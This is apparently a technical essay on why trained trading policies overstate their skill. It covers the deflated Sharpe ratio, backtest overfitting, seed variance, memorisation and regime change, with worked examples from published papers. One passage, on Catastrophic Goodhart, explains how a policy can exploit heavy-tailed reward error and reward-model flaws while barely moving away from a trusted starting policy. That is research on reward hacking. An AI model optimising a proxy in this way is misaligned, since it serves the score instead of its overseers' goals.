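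In *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the opponent also learns. It sets market conditions rather than trading, and it learned to move the price against the market maker. *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the same game to a market where orders arrive in clusters and trades move the price. No real trader controls a market so completely, so the damage in these games is closer to a worst case than to a forecast, and researchers use such opponents mainly for training.

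Other traders can also hurt a policy unintentionally, by following the same signal. In the data of Noble and colleagues, about a quarter of events came within roughly 29 microseconds of the previous one, too soon to be reactions to it. Many probably came from traders racing to act on the same information. A simulator that spaces events in the conventional random way underestimates these races and lets the agent win too often. More rivals are likely to act on a stronger signal, so a policy will tend to miss the trades that looked best in training.

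## Why the best training result overstates skill

Even if the reward left nothing out and the simulator behaved exactly like the market, the policy with the highest training score would usually score lower on new data than it did in training, because part of its lead is luck.

### How much of a score is skill

Under the formula for regressional Goodhart, the expected skill behind a score is the score multiplied by skill's share of the total variance.

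If daily returns are independent, an annualised Sharpe ratio measured over $y$ years has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{y}$, or 1 after a single year. The spread of true Sharpe ratios across policies is harder to know. Suppose they are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. Skill then accounts for 0.25/1.25, or one fifth, of the variance in one-year scores. A policy with a measured Sharpe ratio of 2.5 has an expected true value of 0.5, and a 13 per cent chance of a true value below zero.

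A longer test considerably reduces the overstatement. If the same Sharpe ratio of 2.5 came from five years of data, the expected true value would be about 1.4. The estimate depends just as much on how widely skill is assumed to vary. If true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of only 0.2, the expected true value for a one-year score of 2.5 would be about 0.1.

A developer could estimate the spread of skill from the scores. If 100 unrelated policies have one-year Sharpe ratios with a variance of 1.25, and noise accounts for 1 of that, skill accounts for the remaining 0.25. However, a variance computed from 100 scores has a standard error of about 0.18, so the estimate for skill could easily have been 0.1 or 0.4.

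### The best of many trials

Suppose a developer trains 100 independent agents, none of which has any skill, and tests each one for a year. Their Sharpe ratios average zero with a standard deviation of 1, but the best of the 100 has an expected Sharpe ratio of about 2.5. The table shows how this figure depends on the number of agents and the length of the test.

| Agents without skill | Expected best Sharpe ratio, one year | Expected best Sharpe ratio, five years |
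| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 |

If the agents' true Sharpe ratios instead had a standard deviation of 0.5, the best of 100 would score about 2.8 in one year and have an expected true value of 0.56. Choosing it would be sensible, since the average agent has a true value of zero, but expecting another 2.8 would be a mistake. A developer who looks only at the winning backtest can't tell these two groups of agents apart.

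Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) warn in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* that investors usually can't make this correction, because analysts rarely report how many configurations they tried. *The rise of quantitative investing*, a post on their Math Investor blog, adds that enough variations, or a short enough backtest, can produce almost any Sharpe ratio. They also proposed a minimum backtest length, which increases with the number of configurations. With five years of data, for example, about 45 independent attempts are enough to raise the expected best Sharpe ratio of worthless strategies to 1.

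Developers of learned policies can easily undercount their trials. Each learning rate, network size and reward weight they test on the same data is another trial. So is each saved version of a policy if they compare versions on that data and keep the best.

In the simplest case, a strategy chosen purely by luck earns nothing on average afterwards. Bailey and colleagues show that it can lose money on average when past price movements affect later ones. For example, if unusually large rises tend to reverse, the policy with the best backtest may be one that held the asset during such a rise, and it may still hold the asset when the price falls back.

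Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, compared backtests with later results for 888 strategies that people had developed on Quantopian, an online platform for algorithmic trading. The backtests covered 2010 to 2015, and the later results ran from June 2015 to February 2016. LeCompte reports in *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies* that each backtest statistic explained only 1 to 2 per cent of the variation in the corresponding later result. The correlation for annual returns was negative.

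The weak relationship does not by itself show that the strategies were overfitted, meaning fitted to accidents of the past data, because eight months is a very short test. If true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.3 and each backtest covered five years, noise alone would reduce the explained share to about 2 per cent, or to about 8 per cent if the standard deviation were 0.5. But independent noise would not make the correlation negative, so prices that depend on their own past or a change in the market may have contributed. Ranking these strategies by their backtests would have helped an investor very little in predicting their results over the following months.

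### The deflated Sharpe ratio

*The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) turns the argument that the best of many trials overstates skill into a test that corrects for the number of trials and for returns that are not normally distributed.

The first step is to calculate how well the best strategy would probably have done without any skill. With $N$ independent trials, whose measured Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{trials}}$, the expected maximum is approximately

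$$SR_0=\sigma_{\text{trials}}\left[(1-c)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)+c\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)\right]$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, $e$ is about 2.718 and $c$ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. For 100 trials, the expression in brackets is 2.53.

The second step compares the winner's Sharpe ratio with this benchmark:

$$DSR=\Phi\!\left(\frac{(SR-SR_0)\sqrt{n-1}}{\sqrt{1-s\,SR+\frac{k-1}{4}SR^2}}\right)$$

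$n$ is the number of returns, $s$ their skewness and $k$ their kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme returns are common. Both formulas use non-annualised Sharpe ratios, so with daily data the developer divides the annual figures by $\sqrt{252}$.

Suppose the best of 100 policies has an annual Sharpe ratio of 3 over one year, and the 100 ratios have a standard deviation of 1. In daily terms, $SR$ is 0.189 and $SR_0$ is 0.159. With normally distributed returns, the deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.68. If the developer had tested only this one policy and compared it with zero, the same formula would have given 0.998. To reach 0.95 after 100 trials, the best policy would need an annual Sharpe ratio of about 4.2.

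The shape of the returns matters less in this example. A skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 10, which describe a policy with occasional large losses, lower the result only from 0.68 to 0.66. The correction works only if such losses appear in the data.

The fynance documentation page *deflated_sharpe_ratio* describes the result as the probability that the advantage survives the correction for multiple trials. The chance that a policy is skilful also depends on how common skill is among the policies tested, so a value of 0.68 does not mean a 68 per cent chance of skill.

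The number of trials is the least reliable input. A hundred versions of one neural network usually behave alike, so counting them as 100 independent trials makes $N$ too large. The formula partly corrects for this, because similar policies receive similar scores, which reduces $\sigma_{\text{trials}}$. Developers who forget their discarded experiments make $N$ too small. The related method in Harvey (2013) also depends on the number of tests. It applies a "haircut" to the reported Sharpe ratio and calculates the profit that a strategy must exceed to count as significant.

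### The probability of backtest overfitting

A common precaution is to choose a policy on one part of the data and test it on another part, called the hold-out. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2017), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, consider this unreliable for investment backtests. The hold-out may cover an unusual period, and a developer who returns to it after each failure is also selecting on it. Their alternative divides the data in many ways and checks how often the winner on one half does poorly on the other. For $H$ policies, the procedure has five steps:

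1. Put the returns in a table with one row for each time step and one column for each policy.
2. Cut the table into an even number of consecutive blocks. Choose half of them as the in-sample data and keep the rest as out-of-sample data.
3. Find the policy that did best in-sample, and rank its out-of-sample result among those of all $H$ policies, with 1 for the worst and $H$ for the best.
4. Divide that rank by $H+1$ to get a relative rank $\omega$, and compute $\lambda=\ln\frac{\omega}{1-\omega}$. This number is negative when the winner finishes in the lower half.
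5. Repeat for every possible choice of blocks. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of choices for which $\lambda$ is negative.

If the best of 50 policies ranks 20th from the bottom on the other half of the data, $\omega$ is 20/51 and $\lambda$ is −0.44, so that split counts as overfitting. If it ranks 45th from the bottom, $\lambda$ is 2.01 and the split does not count. When no policy has any skill, the in-sample winner is equally likely to finish at any rank, so the share of splits that count as overfitting averages about one half.

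The procedure needs no assumption about the distribution of returns. It also doesn't need the number of independent trials if the table includes all the policies the developer tried. However, it only compares those policies with one another, so if all 50 lose money and the same one always loses least, the probability of overfitting is zero.

### Testing crypto agents for overfitting

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* (Gort, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used this measure to reject learned policies before testing them on new data. The agents traded ten cryptocurrencies at five-minute intervals. Their reward was the change in portfolio value after a 0.3 per cent fee on each trade, and the simulator ignored slippage.

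Gort and colleagues divided their training data, which ran from 2 February to 30 April 2022, into five periods. They trained on every combination of three periods and validated on the other two, which gave ten splits. For each agent they tried 50 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and network size. They reasoned that 50 random attempts have at least a 90 per cent chance of including one of the best 5 per cent of settings. But picking the highest score also selects for luck, because even if all 50 settings were equally good, the expected top score would be about 2.2 standard deviations above the average.

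To estimate the probability of overfitting, the researchers cut the table of validation returns into 14 blocks, which can be divided into two equal halves in 3,432 ways. They rejected any agent whose probability of overfitting was 10 per cent or more. All agents then traded from 1 May to 27 June 2022, a period in which the crypto market crashed twice.

| Agent or benchmark | Probability of overfitting | Return in the test |
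| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, ten splits | 8.0% | −35.0% |
| PPO, five-fold cross-validation | 7.9% | −55.5% |
| PPO, one validation period | 17.5% | −49.4% |
| TD3 | 9.6% | −59.1% |
| SAC | 21.3% | −59.5% |
| Equal amounts of all ten currencies | – | −47.8% |
| Broad crypto index | – | −50.8% |

Gort and colleagues conclude that the less overfitted agents earned higher returns, but the table supports this only for the first PPO agent. The PPO agent with the lowest probability of overfitting lost more than the one they rejected for a probability of 17.5 per cent. TD3, another reinforcement learning algorithm, also passed the test and then lost more than the equal-weight portfolio.

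The first agent's smaller loss isn't strong evidence of skill either. Its volatility was about half that of the equal-weight portfolio, which suggests it held less crypto. An investor who kept half the money in cash and divided the rest equally among the ten currencies would have lost only about 24 per cent. It is hard to tell skill from caution in a test covering 58 days of falling prices.

The agents also followed a rule to sell everything when an index of crypto volatility exceeded a threshold. Gort and colleagues set that threshold to the average of the index during the two crashes. Both crashes fell within the test period, so a trader could not have known this number on 1 May. This hindsight affects the comparison with the benchmarks more than the comparison between agents.

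The 10 per cent cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary. Gort and colleagues call it a significance level and say that it allows a 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a sound agent. But the procedure measures the share of splits in which the winner ranked in the lower half, which doesn't establish that error rate. *Backtesting and Validation*, a course chapter on testing strategies, attributes a 5 per cent cut-off to Bailey and colleagues, and all five agents would have failed it.

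### Random seeds

Training a neural network involves chance even when the data and settings stay the same. A number called the seed starts the random-number generator, which sets the network's initial weights and the actions it happens to try. If a developer trains with several seeds and reports the best result, each seed counts as another trial.

*AI Trading's Alpha Singularity*, a preprint by Li, Liu and Liu (2026) of the company Panda AI, shows how widely such results can vary. One of the methods they tested was AlphaGen, which uses PPO to build formulas that predict share returns rather than to place orders. Its reward is the correlation between a formula's predictions and actual returns. The researchers combined 30 formulas into a portfolio of shares from the CSI 1000, an index of smaller Chinese companies. The portfolio bought the tenth of shares with the highest predictions and bet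 against the tenth with the lowest.

The method was trained on data from 2014 to 2019 and tested on 91 trading days from January to May 2026. One seed gave a Sharpe ratio of 1.334 and another gave −3.06. The mean over three seeds was −0.755, which puts the third at about −0.54. Someone who saw only the best run would have concluded that the method works.

Li and colleagues attribute the gap of 4.4 to the seed alone. The seed did cause the runs to differ, but the policies' true quality may have differed by much less than that. A Sharpe ratio measured over 91 days has a standard error of about 1.7, so equally good portfolios with different shares could receive very different scores. The researchers' 95 per cent confidence interval for the first seed runs from −1.97 to 4.37. The standard deviation between the three seeds was 2.2, not much larger than the standard error of a single test.

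The same caution applies to the researchers' own system, Agora, which uses language models to develop both the formulas and the criteria for judging them. Agora reached a Sharpe ratio of 1.87, but the researchers ran it with only one seed because a full run took about 60 hours. Its daily returns did not differ significantly from those of the best AlphaGen run (p = 0.42).

Other methods in the comparison did well in training and poorly in the final test. A genetic search settled on 30 equivalent versions of one formula. Their predictions correlated positively with returns in training, but the portfolio's Sharpe ratio in 2026 was −1.74. A language model that revised its formulas over ten rounds raised its training correlation from 0.038 to 0.053, but its portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of −0.47. Li and colleagues attribute the poor test results to overfitting to a fixed measure. A change in the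 market could have had a similar effect, since six years separated the training data from the test.

### When extreme scores are mostly error

The formula for regressional Goodhart assumes that the noise is normal. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examine what happens when the error has heavy tails. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. Formally, for every $a>0$,

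$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{ax}\,P(X>x)=\infty$$

They write the score as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ an independent error, and select only cases where $U$ is at least $t$. If the error has a heavy tail and the true value has a sufficiently lighter one, then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}E[V\mid X+V\ge t]=E[V]$$

The strictest selection is therefore no better than choosing at random. An extreme score most likely comes from one enormous error, and such an error is almost as likely for a bad policy as for a good one. The theorem requires a slightly stronger form of heavy tail, in which a very large sum of two errors almost always comes from one huge error rather than two moderately large ones.

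Suppose half of all policies are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of −1. Each policy's score is its true value plus an error. In one case, the error is normal with a standard deviation of 1. In the other, it exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ for every $x$ above 1. To score above 5, a good policy needs an error above 4 and a bad one needs an error above 6. In the second case, these errors have probabilities of 1/64 and 1/216, so 77 per cent of the policies that score above 5 are good.

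| Score must exceed | Good policies among those selected, normal error | Good policies among those selected, heavy-tailed error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 99% | 96% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 77% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 65% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 53% |

Stricter selection keeps improving the result when error is normal, but when error is heavy-tailed, the developer would do best to use a low threshold and choose at random among the policies that pass. Kwa and colleagues prove that if error has very light tails and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit as selection becomes stricter.

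Heavy tails also weaken a common safeguard. Developers sometimes penalise a policy for moving away from a trusted starting policy, and they measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here $Q$ and $P$ are the probability distributions under the old and new policies. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose the old policy's reward exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$. A new policy whose reward exceeds 1,000 in 1 per cent of cases raises the average by about 20, with a divergence of 0.08. A policy whose reward exceeds 100,000 in one case out of 10,000 raises the average by the same amount, with a divergence of only 0.0013. For the same gain in average reward, the penalty is therefore smaller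 when the errors are rarer and more extreme.

The paper's experiments concern language models. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, networks that score a language model's answers, and found distributions that mostly looked light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with unusually high rewards, but the best ones offered too little reward to justify the divergence needed to produce them. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so it doesn't rule out larger errors elsewhere.

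Light tails are not a full guarantee, because the theorems behind that guarantee require error and true value to be independent. Kwa and colleagues think this assumption fails in practice, and suggest that its failure explains why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall during training. In one of their examples, the score contains a large error when the true value lies between −1 and 1, and no error otherwise. The highest scores then come almost entirely from cases with a true value of at most 1, even though much better cases exist. The trading equivalent would be a group of mediocre policies that make large bets and get noisier scores than the good policies.

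Kwa and colleagues did not test trading policies, so applying their heavy-tail result here is an inference. They mention that financial returns are heavy-tailed, but that alone does not mean the error in a policy's score is too. Much depends on how the score is calculated. Total profit can come mostly from one lucky day, while the Sharpe ratio limits that day's effect because a huge gain also increases the standard deviation. If one winning day dominates a year of trading, the annualised Sharpe ratio is close to 1 no matter how large the gain.

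Simulator errors are another possible source of heavy tails. If the simulator occasionally fills an order at an impossible price, a policy that finds this error may score far above all others. A developer could check for this by removing each policy's best day or best trade and ranking the policies again. If the leader drops to the middle, most of its lead came from a single event. Bounding the reward would prevent such extreme scores, but the reward would also no longer reflect the full size of large, real gains and losses.

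### Memorised price paths

The deflated Sharpe ratio takes the number of trials as an input, but training a single neural network already searches over an enormous number of possible policies. A large network can fit chance patterns in the recorded prices even if the developer trains it only once. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution* examines this problem for policies that sell a fixed quantity of shares within a set time.

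The paper divides what the agent observes into two parts. The state consists of the remaining time and the shares still to sell, and it depends on the agent's actions. The context consists of market information, such as prices and the order book, which the paper assumes the agent cannot influence. A simulator can run millions of sales, but it takes the context from a fixed set of recorded days, so more simulation only gives the agent more practice on the same price paths.

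The first theorem in the paper gives a lower limit on the amount of data needed. Suppose that an algorithm must estimate the value of every action to within $\epsilon$, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. For certain problems of this kind, the number of recorded context samples it needs grows at least in proportion to

$$\frac{N_c}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}\,\ln\frac{N_c}{\delta}$$

where $N_c$ is the number of different contexts and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Twice as many contexts require slightly more than twice as much data, and halving the permitted error requires four times as much. An additional market indicator with ten possible values can multiply the number of contexts by ten. With several hundred inputs, as in Aiden's case, almost every moment in the data is unique.

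The problems used in the proof have a simple hidden structure. All their contexts belong to a few types, but the algorithm doesn't know which context belongs to which type, so it has to learn about each one separately. The second theorem shows what happens if it knows the types. With $N_x$ types, a number of samples proportional to

$$\frac{N_x^2}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}\,\ln\frac{N_x}{\delta}$$

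is then sufficient. Suppose there are a million contexts of 100 types and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the second expression is a tenth of the first. The comparison is only a rough guide to real markets, because the second theorem also assumes that the developer can collect samples of any type on demand.

The first test used an artificial price that moved randomly around a constant trend. The agent saw the last 30 price changes and decided how to spread its sales over the next 30 steps. Its reward was its average selling price minus the market's average price, with earlier sales counting slightly more. Only the trend and the volatility could help it predict future prices, and the rest of the price history was noise.

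A standard agent trained on little data memorised the training prices. It learned to recognise a price path and sell nearly everything at its peak. This earned a very high training reward but was useless on a new path, where the peak came at a different time.

The paper proposes two remedies that teach the network to summarise the context by predicting what comes next. The general trend and volatility are easier to predict than the exact time of a future peak, which is mostly unpredictable. In the first method, CASH, the developer chooses what the network predicts, including future volatility, future spreads, and the average, highest and lowest future price relative to the current one. The network first learns to predict these from the current context. The developer then freezes that part of the network and trains the trading policy on its predictions.

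The second method, CATE, also learns which quantities to predict. One network summarises the current context $c$ and another summarises the future context $c'$. The two train together with the policy on the combined loss

$$\mathcal{L}=(\phi_\theta(c)-\phi_\vartheta(c'))^2+\mathcal{L}_{RL1}+\mathcal{L}_{RL2}$$

The first term makes the summary of the future predictable from the present. The second trains the policy on the summary of the present, and the third trains it on the summary of the future. Without the third term, both networks could learn nothing about the market and still predict perfectly by producing the same constant. In the artificial task, the researchers used a simpler version that predicted future price changes directly.

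| Training samples | Standard agent, training / new data | CASH, training / new data | CATE, training / new data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 1.86 / 1.83 | 1.80 / 1.80 | 1.71 / 1.70 |
| 10,000 | 2.54 / 1.60 | 1.83 / 1.81 | 1.77 / 1.73 |
| 1,000 | 4.03 / 1.41 | 2.16 / 1.96 | 2.03 / 1.60 |

The standard agent's training reward more than doubled as the data shrank, while its reward on new data fell by almost a quarter. A developer who compared only training rewards would have chosen the worst agent in the table. CASH did slightly better on new data after training on 1,000 samples than on 100,000. Less data should not help, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 in this table may be due to chance.

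Making the network smaller was not enough. Another agent had to reduce the price history to two numbers, as many as CASH used, but had no predictions to learn. Its reward was close to zero with 10,000 or more samples and unstable with 1,000.

The researchers then used order book data for 100 heavily traded Chinese shares. They trained on April to June 2022, used July to choose settings and tested on August. The table gives the cost relative to TWAP in basis points, or hundredths of a per cent. Negative values mean the agent sold above the average price. The DQN algorithm estimates the value of each action and picks the one with the highest estimate.

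| Method | Training cost | Test cost | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal slices (TWAP schedule) | – | 14.1 | – |
| Fang and colleagues (2021) | −4.9 | 11.9 | 16.8 |
| Tuned DQN | 2.0 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| DQN with CASH | 2.2 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| DQN with CATE | −2.9 | 0.0 | 2.9 |
| Tuned PPO | −1.0 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| PPO with CASH | −4.7 | −4.6 | 0.1 |
| PPO with CATE | −5.0 | −4.9 | 0.1 |

Fang and colleagues' method has the largest gap between training and test results. It trains a policy to imitate a teacher that is given future prices, so the policy may learn to copy decisions that nobody could make without them. In training it was almost as good as PPO with CATE, but in the test it cost 16.8 basis points more. CASH and CATE also use future prices, but only to produce summaries that the network can predict.

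The figures are averages over five seeds, which makes them more reliable than a single run. PPO with CATE also came first in a repeat with data from June to August 2021, at −4.3 against 3.3 for tuned PPO. But the almost perfect match between training and test for PPO with CASH is probably partly luck. Its cost in July was −3.9, so results moved by more than half a basis point from one month to the next.

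The negative costs are less certain than the ranking. Training and testing used the same simulator, so any error in how it fills orders affects both. The simulator includes the cost of using up existing orders in a large sale but ignores the sale's lasting effect on the price. An order of the size used here, 0.5 per cent of a day's volume, would move a share with 2 per cent (200 basis points) daily volatility by $0.5\times200\times\sqrt{0.005}$, or about 7 basis points, under the square-root law with its constant $Y$ at 0.5. That is more than the best agent's reported gain. All the methods sold the same quantity, so the omission matters less when comparing them.

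Training on six months of data instead of three did not clearly reduce test costs. The cost of tuned DQN went from 5.9 to 6.2 basis points, well within the variation between runs. DQN with CATE improved from 0.0 to −0.8, also within that variation. The researchers argue that the inputs are so numerous and noisy that a few more months add little, and that older data may describe a market that has since changed.

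## What a regime change does to a trained policy

A policy that has learned general patterns instead of particular price paths can still fail when those patterns stop holding. The size of the loss depends on what has changed.

### Three kinds of change

The simplest regime change is a new mix of familiar conditions. Suppose a policy earns 2 on a calm day and loses 3 on a turbulent one. If four fifths of the training days were calm, it averaged a profit of 1 a day. If only two fifths of live days are calm, it loses an average of 1 a day, although it trades as well as before in both conditions. A developer can predict this loss by reweighting the training results if the training data contain enough turbulent days.

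A change in market dynamics is harder to anticipate. Prices respond differently to the same state and action. For example, sharp rises that used to reverse now continue. Reweighting the training data doesn't help, because none of it shows the new behaviour.

The reward for an action can also change while prices behave as before. Suppose a policy earns 0.2 cents a share before fees. If the exchange raises its fee from 0.1 to 0.3 cents a share, the same trades go from a profit of 0.1 cents a share to a loss of 0.1 cents.

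A developer can look for the cause by splitting live results by regime and comparing profit before and after costs. If results within each regime are the same as before, the mix of regimes has changed. If profit before costs holds up but profit after costs falls, trading has become more expensive. A fall in profit before costs within a single regime suggests new dynamics. These changes often occur together, because spreads tend to widen when turbulent days become more frequent.

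### How much return a change can cost

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, bounds how much a policy's return can change when the market's dynamics change. The bound uses the total variation distance between the two markets, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If the price rises with probability 0.55 in training and 0.53 in the live market, and otherwise falls, the distance is 0.02. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest such distance over all states and actions.

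Imagine running the same policy in both markets from the same starting state. One can match the random outcomes so that they differ with a probability of at most $\epsilon$ at each step. After $t$ steps, the two runs have separated with a probability of at most $t\epsilon$. If $B$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward, the expected rewards at step $t$ differ by at most $Bt\epsilon$. Discounting these differences and adding them up gives

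$$|J_{\text{live}}(\pi)-J_{\text{train}}(\pi)|\le\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t B\,t\,\epsilon=\frac{\gamma B\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $J$ is the expected discounted total reward. A policy that was optimal in training falls short of the best live policy by at most twice this amount.

A longer horizon affects the bound in two ways. It adds steps at which the two runs can separate, and steps after the separation on which their rewards can differ. The table uses $B = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$.

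| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Largest possible difference in total reward | Bound on the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 |

The bound is informative at 0.9, but at 0.999 it is ten times the largest possible change, so it rules nothing out. It is pessimistic because it assumes that the runs never come back together, whereas a trader in a liquid market can often close a bad position in one step. $\epsilon$ is also hard to measure because it is a maximum over all states, including ones that the data barely cover.

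The bound assumes that each state and action still earns the same expected reward. If that reward changes by up to $\delta$, the limit rises by $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. Zhang (2025) derives this term for misestimated trading costs in the paper on *FR-LUX*, a method for training portfolio policies that account for those costs. If the error is at most 0.01 per step and $\gamma$ is 0.99, a policy's total reward is off by at most 1, and a policy that is optimal under the estimated costs falls short of the true optimum by at most 2. The effect of a reward error grows in proportion to the horizon, while the effect of an error in the dynamics can grow with the horizon's square.

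### A policy that expects the old price level

Suppose an agent has learned that a price returns to 1.00. When the price falls to 0.95, the agent buys and expects to gain 0.05. If the regime has changed and the price now returns to 0.90, the same purchase has an expected loss of 0.05.

The mistake grows as the price falls further. If the agent buys one unit at each cent from 0.95 down to 0.91, it pays 0.93 on average. Its expected total gain would be 0.35 at the old level, but at the new level it has an expected total loss of 0.15. Nothing in its inputs looks unusual, because prices between 0.91 and 0.95 were also common in training.

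An agent that allows for both levels would trade more carefully. If $p$ is the probability that the level is still 1.00, the expected gain from buying at 0.95 is $0.05p-0.05(1-p)$. If opening and closing a position costs 0.01, buying is worthwhile only when $p$ is above 0.6, and betting on a fall is worthwhile only when $p$ is below 0.4. In between, the agent should do nothing.

The agent can update these probabilities with every new price. If $\hat p_k$ is the probability of level $k$ before the new price arrives, and $\ell_k$ is how likely that price would be at level $k$, the new probability is

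$$p_k=\frac{\ell_k\,\hat p_k}{\sum_m \ell_m\,\hat p_m}$$

Macrì, Jaimungal and Lillo (2026) simulate a price of this kind in *Deep reinforcement learning for optimal trading with partial information*. Suppose the price has the speed of return and volatility they use, and the agent considers the two levels equally likely. If the price then falls from 0.95 to 0.91, the probability that the level is 0.90 rises only from 50 to about 68 per cent. The agent therefore needs several prices to be confident of the regime, and may lose money in the meantime.

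The bound is useless in this example. With the same parameters, moving the level by 0.10 shifts the distribution of the next price by about 0.4 in total variation distance. At the discount factor of 0.999 that Macrì and colleagues use, the bound is informative only for distances below about 0.001.

### Agents that know, infer or ignore the regime

In the simplest market that Macrì and colleagues simulate, the level switches at random between 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and stays at each for 50 steps on average. The agent holds between −10 and 10 units, and its reward at each step is the change in the value of its holdings minus a cost of 0.05 per unit traded. All the agents use DDPG, another actor-critic algorithm. Macrì and colleagues tested each agent on 500 runs of 2,000 steps, so a typical run had about 40 level changes.

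An agent that saw the true level earned 110.17 on average, with a standard deviation of 8.90. An agent that saw only the current price and its own holdings earned 8.82, with a standard deviation of 8.76.

Three other agents used a recurrent network to extract information from past prices. One received an estimated probability for each level, another the network's internal numbers, which have no set meaning, and the third a forecast of the next price. Macrì and colleagues also made the market harder by letting the speed of return switch too, and then the volatility. The table gives each agent's mean reward and its CVaR, which here is the average reward in the worst 10 per cent of runs.

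| What switches | Level probabilities | Internal numbers | Price forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level | 25.65 / 19.49 | 15.70 / 13.29 | 8.69 / 7.67 |
| Level and speed | 15.59 / 8.78 | 8.03 / 5.55 | 2.95 / 2.42 |
| Level, speed and volatility | 4.52 / −1.62 | 1.28 / −5.08 | −0.08 / −0.27 |

Inferring the level clearly helped, but even the best agent closed only about a sixth of the gap between an agent that ignores the level and one that knows it. Given ten past prices, its network's probabilities were close to the best possible estimate, differing from the exact formula's by an average total variation distance of 0.09. The rest of the gap may come from information that past prices don't contain, or from DDPG making poor use of the probabilities. An agent trading on the exact probabilities would have helped to separate these explanations, but the experiment did not include one.

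Macrì and colleagues give no CVaR for the agents that know or ignore the level. In the simplest market, a normal distribution with each agent's reported mean and standard deviation reproduces the CVaR of the other three agents to within 0.3. The same calculation gives about −6.6 for the agent that ignores the level. If that estimate is roughly right, the price forecast turned a loss in the worst tenth of runs into a gain of 7.67 without raising the average reward.

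In the hardest market, the agent with level probabilities still had the highest mean, but it lost money in its worst runs. The forecasting agent had the smallest tail loss because it had almost stopped trading.

A longer price history did not always improve the estimates. The average distance from the exact probabilities was 0.155 with 5 past prices, 0.070 with 20 and 0.121 with 100. Macrì and colleagues used the same training budget for each length, so a network with 100 inputs might do better with more training.

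These experiments test whether agents recognize familiar regimes. The same levels appeared in training and testing. The researchers trained the best agent's network on the true level at each step, which nobody knows in a real market. If the level moved to 0.80, that network would still divide its probability among 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1.

Macrì and colleagues also traded a combination of Intel shares and a semiconductor fund. They trained on data from 29 August to 4 September 2025, estimated two price levels, and tested on 5 September. On a rescaled price, the agent with level probabilities made 1.296, while the agent with internal numbers lost 0.643. A conventional rule with a single fixed level made money early in the day but ended with a loss of 0.146. Macrì and colleagues suggest that it could not adjust when the level changed, as in the example above. The evidence is weak because the winning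 agent's average reward per step was only 1.2 times its standard error, and the test day would contain only about three level changes at the estimated switching rate. The researchers describe the work as a proof of concept.

### The FinMMEval competition entry

FinMMEval is a set of financial tasks for AI systems at the CLEF 2026 conference. In one task, participants decide each day, for Bitcoin and Tesla shares separately, whether to hold the asset, bet against it or stay out. *CLaC @ FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (Neagu, Khan and Kosseim, 2026) trained four kinds of agent for this task, using a basic policy-gradient method (PG), PPO, DDPG and deep Q-learning (DQL). DQL is also the method behind the DQN agents in the execution experiments described earlier.

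Each agent received 15 inputs, including recent price trends, trading volume, the date, its previous position and a daily news score from a small language model. Its daily reward was

$$r_t=\ln\frac{V_t}{V_{t-1}}-\ln\frac{c_t}{c_{t-1}}$$

where $V$ is the value of its portfolio and $c$ the price of the asset. Buying and holding therefore earns zero every day, whatever the market does. Subtracting the asset's return removes much of the noise without changing which policy is best, as long as the agent's trades don't affect the price.

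Neagu and colleagues trained on data up to the end of 2022. They tried 180 combinations of settings for each algorithm and asset, chose the one with the highest Sharpe ratio from January 2023 to August 2024, and then retrained each agent from scratch. The test ran from August 2025 to 12 April 2026. The training reward included a cost of 0.2 per cent whenever the position changed, but the test included no trading costs because the competition has none.

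| Asset and agent | Validation return | Test return | Validation Sharpe | Test Sharpe | Largest fall from a peak in test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla, buy and hold | 105.94% | 16.45% | 1.24 | 0.61 | 29.93% |
| Tesla, PG | 101.76% | 13.96% | 1.21 | 0.55 | 29.93% |
| Tesla, PPO | 169.50% | 2.54% | 1.75 | 0.24 | 28.38% |
| Tesla, DQL | 830.30% | 52.62% | 3.29 | 1.38 | 35.76% |
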